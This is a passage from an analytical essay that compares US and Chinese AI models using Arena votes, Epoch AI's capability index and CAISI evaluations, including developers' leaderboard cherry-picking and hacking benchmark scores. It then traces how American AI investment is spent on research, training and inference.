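Companies may also be able to raise their Arena scores without making generally better models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues this from a study of about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena and had asked the site why one of them appeared so rarely. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but much of it rests on data that others can examine.

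Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the model they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. Choosing the best of many variants raises the published score in two ways. Some variants get lucky votes, and the highest scorer is likely to be one of them. The variants may also really differ, in which case the developer can pick the one that best suits Arena's voters.

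Singh and colleagues tried this themselves with Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Then they entered two variants of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097. That difference is almost exactly the gap between Claude and Dola-Seed. The margins of error were 18 to 29 points either way, so luck may account for part of the 38-point difference.

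Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected noise. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It added that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as the site has room for.

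Arena is right that a lucky score falls back as people continue to vote. But even Arena's figure of 11 points is more than a quarter of the American lead, which is not negligible while a model is new. New votes also do not remove the advantage of a variant that the developer chose because it pleases Arena's voters. Arena regards that advantage as a real improvement, which it is if the goal is to please those voters. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped over this cherry-picking. Arena later promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes have come in after release.

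The second complaint is that some developers get far more data from Arena than others. Each time a model appears on the site, its developer can see what a real person asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the site's contests on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

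Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The win rate on a test called ArenaHard was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the Arena site itself, but it doesn't show that the gain would be zero.

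It is hard to tell which country benefits. Most of the extra data and private tests went to American companies, and Arena was more likely to withdraw open-weight models, which include many of the best Chinese ones. That suggests the American lead is somewhat inflated. But ByteDance's top model is closed, the paper does not identify Anthropic as a heavy user of private tests, and the evidence predates the AI Index scores by a year. These problems are a good reason to distrust differences of 10 or 20 points between companies, but a weaker reason to think the 39-point gap should be larger or smaller.

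### Easy questions hide differences

Arena's voters ask whatever they like, and many of their questions are not very hard. In the data Chiang and colleagues described, conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges, and 77% were in English compared with 5% in Chinese. LMSYS noted in May 2023 that a small open-weight model could do as well as GPT-4 on easy questions. Two weeks later, it said a major limitation of the site was that users wrote too few hard questions to separate the models, and often could not tell which answer was better when they did.

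Both problems pull the result toward 50%. Suppose that four fifths of the questions are so easy that voters like both models' answers equally, and that the American model always gives the better answer to the rest. If voters recognize the better answer to a hard question 60% of the time and otherwise guess, the American model gets 80% of the votes on hard questions and 50% on easy ones, an average of 56%. A 39-point gap on Arena is therefore compatible with one model being better on every hard question.

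Those numbers are invented, and a slight advantage on every kind of question could produce the same 56%. Arena's users may also ask harder questions now than they did in 2023. But the example shows why a narrow gap in votes does not establish a narrow gap in ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks.

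Voters also penalize models for things that have little to do with ability. LMSYS roughly estimated that Google's PaLM 2 lost about a fifth of its contests in May 2023 because it refused to answer, and added that casual users mind a refusal more than a subtle mistake. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care about those reactions. But finding out whether Chinese models can do the same difficult work as American ones requires tests with checkable answers, such as those run by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models.

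## Measure the gap in months and on harder tests

On tests with checkable answers, the best public Chinese models of 2026 were mostly four to eight months behind the best American ones. These estimates come mainly from Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. Both combine many tests into one score, because a single test covers few skills and can't separate the leading models once they all answer nearly everything correctly.

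### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calls its combined score the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher. A program then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out two advantages of this approach. The models need not all have taken the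 same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

The ECI's zero point is as arbitrary as Arena's, so percentages of ECI scores are not meaningful either. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and the longest one ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI measured the lag for every day up to December 2025 on which both countries had a score. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last day on which the leading American model was no better, counting models within one point of each other as equal.

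A lag defined this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. It is also very sensitive to small differences in score. In mid-December 2025, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier, had 146.8, so the lag was eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been five or six months. Half a point is well within Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max, which runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The average over almost three years is more trustworthy than the lag on any one day.

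### Whether China ever led

Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top, while Epoch AI found no Chinese model at the frontier. Both can be right, because Arena votes and test scores measure different things. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was nearly tied with the top American model on Arena, but its ECI score of 139.3 was lower than those of two American models released soon after it. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, scored 141.0, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February, scored 141.6.

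Epoch AI's finding is a little less firm than it sounds. On the ECI, R1's margin of error reaches up to 141.2 and o3-mini's reaches down to 138.0, so the two could have been equally capable in early 2025. A Chinese lead at the end of that year is much harder to believe, because by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points, almost nine more than Qwen3-Max.

### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

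In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones. It found that from 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the frontier. This gap can differ from the one between the US and China, because open-weight models include American ones such as Google's Gemma 4 and exclude closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. The distinction made little difference that spring, because Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 points and Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

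Epoch AI also changed its rule for catching up between the two analyses, so the results don't establish that China cut its lag from seven months to four. In the newer analysis, Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably weaker can count as equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Its previous estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so that gap had probably widened slightly.

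Eight points is also a larger gap than four months suggests. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its largest open-weight model up to then, on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and compared it with three American models on nine tests.

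| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
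| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (the same) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (the same) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the nine tests are held out, meaning their questions are not public and developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, owns the questions in the other, ARC-AGI-2, and calls them "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI estimated V4's result on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

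The combined score also comes from item response theory, but from a simpler version than Epoch AI's. CAISI gives a difficulty to every single task instead of to whole benchmarks, and it leaves out the slope. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* the task's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from Arena with a task in place of the second model. CAISI also stretches the results as Arena does, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 means 14 times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. Fitting the scale took results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five subject areas.

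CAISI then drew a trend line through each country's best models and found the Chinese line roughly eight months behind. V4 scored similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so this margin amounts to only about two weeks and matters far less than the choice of tests.

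### Where the eight months come from

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI's table shows why its estimate differs from DeepSeek's. On six of the nine tests, V4 is within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. These six tests alone would support DeepSeek's estimate. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points.

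One explanation is that Chinese developers train harder for the well-known public tests. Epoch AI suggests this may be why open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and it warns that its own lag estimates may be too low as a result. But this can't be the whole explanation, because V4 did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public website. These three tests may also be harder. The mathematics tests hardly separate the models, since even GPT-5.4 mini gets 90% or more.

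The most obvious objection is that an American agency is judging the American industry's main rival. In 2025 NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST has since renamed the agency, whose web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing "adversary" systems and "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks. Nobody outside the agency can rerun PortBench, and by July CAISI had published only a short description of it.

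CAISI has some answers to this. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not drop any on which V4 did well. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven tests. Since V4's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can repeat the seven public tests. The secrecy of PortBench's questions is a real drawback, but the test would soon stop being held-out if they were published.

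The weighting is more open to criticism. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each in the evaluation of V4, so each of those tests counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. A different, equally reasonable weighting would have given a smaller gap. CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on each programming or hacking task. Equal limits are fair in one sense, but they penalize a model that would have solved the task with a higher limit. Eight months is a sound estimate for long, difficult and unfamiliar tasks, but probably too high for ordinary use.

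### GLM-5.2 and the missing test

CAISI's next full evaluation gave a shorter lag. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the overall capabilities of the model, released on 16 June 2026, near those of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the lag was six months. In hacking, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

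The gap may have narrowed from eight months to six partly because the tests changed. The July report does not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had scored 33 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, the one private test of capability that remained, the newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 42%, slightly below V4's 44% and far below Opus 4.8's 61% and GPT-5.5's 78%. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 on the hacking challenges (39% against an estimated 32%) and about the same in science.

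Nothing here suggests that CAISI was trying to make GLM-5.2 look bad. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

### Kimi K3, five weeks or five months behind

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted how often K3 came out ahead of each American rival:

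| American model | Days on the market before K3 | Tests on which K3 did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 30 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 19 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 12 of 35 |

These results persuaded many people that China had caught up. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after K3 and a new model from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper.

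But Moonshot chose the 35 tests. Twelve cover images and 12 cover work as an agent, where the model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Only eight cover coding and three cover knowledge and reasoning. Scaling01 found no tests of hacking, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics.

K3 also did well on some tests that Moonshot did not run. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came first in Arena's ranking for web pages. On KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast low-level code for AI chips, it matched Fable 5. But in Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was seven months old.

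Scaling01 estimated the lag on two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed the American frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, it trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months, with a score of roughly 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gave 6.1 months. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. That seems right, but the ECI score is a blogger's own calculation from incomplete results, some of them Moonshot's, with a margin of error from 153.9 to 158.2.

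The only government tests of K3 covered hacking, and CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could run only a selection of them because of how K3 was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, succeeded in none of K3's 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

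The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so even a completed attack is weaker evidence than one on a real company would be. Although Britain is an American ally, its participation partly answers the complaint that only one interested government does the testing.

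### The gap in the autumn of 2026

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment of 17 September, cited in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an article for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, used a version of the ECI made only from cybersecurity tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The progress was also uneven. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes gains in a narrower set of skills, not a model that had overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI overall.

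Press reports in September gave very different impressions of the gap. In *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported for the Associated Press that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. Their sources included Stanford HAI's report, whose Arena scores were six months old by then. The New York Times put the gap at around six months. That agrees with CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 and with the result of Epoch AI's stricter rule for open-weight models, so the figure probably comes from similar test scores rather than from Arena.

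In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysts had measured about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. They attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. The article does not name the test behind these percentages. It mentions Artificial Analysis but does not connect it to Bloomberg's figure.

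The 3% does not confirm Stanford HAI's 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 15% early in 2026, around the time Stanford HAI put it at 2.7%, so the two must be measuring different things. Without knowing the scale, we can't tell whether 3% is a few weeks of progress or half a year. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. His estimate is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, but it is easier to interpret than the percentage.

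By early December the strongest public American models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. All three are newer than the models in the Kimi K3 comparisons, and NIST listed no evaluation of a Chinese model newer than GLM-5.3. If no Chinese developer had improved on K3's ECI score since July, the lag would have grown to nine or ten months by December. That is an upper limit, since GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash are probably better than K3 in at least some respects. A reasonable estimate of the lag between public models at the end of 2026 is about six months on difficult tests, though four to nine months is plausible.

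### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates use release dates, so they leave out unreleased models, and American companies increasingly withhold their best ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of the size of the effect. Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organizations. Scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, with an ECI of 160, in June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public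 model, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including the restricted model almost doubles the American lead on that test, from 19 points to 36.

Secret models affect the lag in months less directly. The lag is measured from the date when American models were last at the level of today's best Chinese one, and a much stronger secret model does not change that date. Scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 is the same with or without Mythos Preview. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would change the lag. If OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex two months before its release, and Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, the true lag is two months longer. Scaling01 suspects that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

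The gap can also be measured by how long a Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model. Unreleased models greatly affect this measure. Scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected a Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave late December 2026, or almost nine months. Both estimates extrapolate from a handful of models, but they are about twice as long as the same author's backward-looking estimate.

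Much less is known about what Chinese companies hold back. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA, and limited its most sensitive hacking functions to selected users. A two-week delay hardly matters. But the Chinese models that CAISI has evaluated, from DeepSeek's first ones and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 to GLM-5.3, are open-weight, while ByteDance's top model is closed. If ByteDance or Alibaba has something better than the open-weight models, released or not, CAISI's estimates of the gap are too high. American companies probably hold back more, because they have said so and because the capabilities of Mythos Preview are on record, but nobody outside the Chinese companies can check what those companies hold back.

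### Which measure to use

| Measure | Date | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena score | March 2026 | 39 points, or 56% of votes | Many easy questions |
| ECI, by country (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Half a point can change a day's lag by months |
| ECI, open-weight against frontier (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule; 8 points | Not a comparison of countries |
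| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | Three of nine tests produce most of it |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months | No test of abstract reasoning |
| ECI of Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | Unofficial and based on incomplete results |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | Mostly agents and short coding tasks |
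| ECI for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months | One field, and open-weight models only |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | Unnamed test |

Arena suits a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, and the Artificial Analysis index suits one that wants an assistant for routine programming. The best Chinese models are close enough to the American ones on both that a company could reasonably choose on price. Held-out tests such as PortBench are the best guide for long or unfamiliar work, and the American lead on them was still large in the summer of 2026. Cybersecurity officials can use Barry's estimate or the government tests of hacking, which directly measure the ability that worries them.

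The ECI by country is the most suitable measure for testing whether American money buys a lead, because it tracks general capability over time. CAISI's estimates serve as a check. The lead to compare with the spending is therefore about half a year in public models, and probably more in the models that American companies have not released.

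## Follow the American money to its uses

Very little of the $285.9 billion went into improving the best American model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest American developers that depend on investors, together spent about $12.4 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025, which is 4% of the total. This explains much of why the American lead is so modest despite the spending. It explains much less of the ratio between the countries, because money for Chinese AI also went mostly to other things. Generative AI received 57% of American private investment in 2025 and only 12% of Chinese private investment.

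### What investors funded

Stanford HAI breaks private investment down by use only for the world as a whole. The largest category, which combines infrastructure, models, research and governance, received $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion total. Data management came next at $31.6 billion, followed by the "internet of things" (sensors, appliances and other connected devices) at $14.6 billion, healthcare at $11.8 billion and pharmaceuticals at $10.6 billion. Few companies in these smaller categories were trying to build a better general-purpose model.

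Even if every dollar in the largest category was American, half of the American total went to other categories. If American investors divided their money among categories the way investors did worldwide, they put about $119 billion into the largest one.

The developers of frontier models received much less. Stanford HAI's timeline lists $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic, and $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by former OpenAI researchers. These rounds add up to $55 billion, or 19% of the American total. The timeline omits some large rounds, such as the $10 billion in debt and equity that xAI raised in July 2025. Adding xAI's round would bring the share to 23%. The share is unlikely to be much higher, since Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* estimated that the frontier companies in its data had raised roughly $100 billion in their entire history up to about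 September 2025.

Deal size is a poor guide to frontier spending, because some of the 28 deals above $1 billion went to companies that mainly sell applications. Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in one round. California's share is also a poor guide. Companies there received $218 billion, over three quarters of the American total, but the state also has application startups and chip designers, in addition to OpenAI and Anthropic.

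Filtering the Chinese figure in the same way makes the ratio larger. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news article about a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. That is roughly $1.25 billion, against $53 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, a ratio of about 42 to 1. This comparison omits ByteDance and Alibaba, which pay for their models from revenue, so it is a poor measure of the countries' total budgets. But it does rule out the idea that the 23-to-1 ratio comes from American investors' preference for healthcare software.

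### Research, training and serving

The next table divides four developers' 2025 spending into computing power for research and training, computing power for inference, and everything else, including staff. Epoch AI took the Chinese figures from documents MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing their shares. Its figures for Anthropic rest on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025. OpenAI's total comes from audited accounts that reached the press, as described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its computing costs come from the Epoch AI data in the AI Index.

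| Developer and period | Total spending | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | $8.3 billion (24%) | $8 billion (24%) | $17.7 billion (52%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion (42%) | $2.7 billion (28%) | $2.9 billion (30%) |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million (45%) | $38 million (12%) | $134 million (43%) |
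| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $183 million (59%) | $9 million (3%) | $120 million (38%) |

The American figures look about right. OpenAI's two computing items add up to 48% of its costs, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cites Anthropic's share-sale documents for computing and infrastructure costs of $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That is consistent with $6.8 billion for the full year, because the bills were rising quickly.

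Companies spend most of their research money on work other than the final training of the models customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what three companies paid for the final run that produces each released model. They divided the model's training compute by the number of calculations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplied the result by an hourly chip rent of $1.50 to $3.00. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training budget of about $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and excluding them lowers it to about 12%.

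The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If final runs took 10% again in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on them, less than 0.5% of American private investment. The other 90% wasn't wasted, since a developer at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work.

Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so inference does not improve the model. Much of OpenAI's inference doesn't bring in revenue either. 张 writes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* that about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and around 5% of its users paid in 2025. 张 also cites reporting that OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year, nearly half of its inference bill, answering users who didn't pay.

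Extra inference per question can still raise a score, because a model often answers better if it can reason for longer. Conversations with users can also supply training data. But neither benefit grows in proportion to the number of users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, grows about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold.

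At Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue from customers covered the cost of serving them. Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, while OpenAI earned $13.1 billion and spent $8 billion. Investors' money mostly went to research, staff and other costs that revenue could not cover. Because a company's total spending includes the cost of serving customers, it is a bad measure of the effort behind its models.

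The gap between the countries' labs also remains large when inference is excluded. Over a full year at the same rates, Anthropic spent about 16 times as much as Z.ai in total and 11 times as much on research and training compute. It spent about 23 times as much as MiniMax in total and 22 times as much on research and training. Z.ai and MiniMax are small companies, and comparable accounts for ByteDance and Alibaba do not exist. Still, investor-funded US labs have research budgets at least ten times those of their closest Chinese equivalents.

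### Rivals doing the same work

A country's Arena score is the score of its best model, which makes competition among American labs look expensive. OpenAI spent twice as much as Anthropic on research and training compute in 2025, but its best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's in March 2026. Arithmetically, the 39-point American lead would have been the same if OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google had spent nothing.

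The labs learn from one another. OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering improves its answers, and rivals soon released their own reasoning models. Several independent attempts also make it more likely that at least one succeeds. The wasted effort is in the experiments that each lab repeats because its competitors keep their results secret. These could be a large part of the 90% that doesn't go to final runs, but nobody outside the companies can measure the overlap.

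Chinese labs also duplicate each other's work. Rhodium Group's revenue comparison covers seven Chinese developers, and Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building language models from scratch. Chinese labs may duplicate less than American ones because many of them publish their weights and describe their methods. That is plausible, but we can't attribute much of the narrow US lead to it without evidence of how much work the American labs duplicate.

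### From a funding round to a model

Money a company raises in one year may not affect its models until two or three years later. The durations below are rough, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Typical duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investors pay what they promised | Up to nine months | OpenAI announced its $40 billion round on 31 March 2025, and the Japanese investor SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December |
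| The developer arranges loans, sites and chips | 3–12 months | Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025 and arranged much of the debt in early 2026 |
| Builders finish a data center and install the chips | 1–2 years | Work on the first Stargate site, in Texas, began in June 2024, and OpenAI was using part of it by September 2025 |
| Researchers run experiments and train a model | 3–9 months | Denain and Wu match spending to models released a quarter later |
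| The developer tests and releases the model | 1–4 months | Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it |

The dates for Anthropic's borrowing come from Epoch AI's study of the company's financing. A developer that rents chips in an existing data center can skip the slowest stage and go from funding to a model in six months to a year. One that needs a new data center should expect it to take at least two years.

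Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, illustrates the delay. The partners announced it on 21 January 2025 and planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for computing power from Oracle as part of the project. The contract begins in 2027, so none of that computing power could have helped a model that people rated in March 2026.

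The labs' losses give an upper limit on how much of 2025's investment could have improved their models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so on Denain and Wu's assumption, spending after about November 2025 came too late to affect it. Over the whole of 2025, Anthropic's costs exceeded its revenue by $5.2 billion and OpenAI's by $20.9 billion. If investors covered all $26 billion with money from that year's rounds, and every dollar improved the models on Arena, 9% of American private investment reached those models. If xAI and the smaller labs needed half as much again, the share was 14%. Both figures are too high, because some of the money came from earlier rounds and some of it paid for sales teams and offices, so a better guess is about 5%.

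The company accounts for 2026 show an even larger gap between money raised and money spent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its revenue had paid for nearly all its other spending.

However, the delay can't fully explain the narrow lead. American AI companies also raised almost 12 times as much as Chinese ones in 2024, and by March 2026 that money had had time to take effect, at least where developers rented their chips. Chinese funding is subject to the delay too. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网, roughly 20 times what they had raised in all of 2025, and most of that has yet to take effect.

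If American money from 2025 was just slow to produce results, the American lead should have grown during 2026. It did not clearly grow among public models, since Chinese models stayed about six to eight months behind on difficult tests from May onward. The strong models that Anthropic and OpenAI have held back from public release fit the idea of a delay better, though nobody can say how much of their strength came from the 2025 funding. A fairer test will come in 2027 and 2028, when the largest data centers built with that funding open.

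### What customers pay for

Investors were buying a share of future profits, and American developers earn far more revenue than Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for late summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year, almost ten times as much as the six leading Chinese developers combined.

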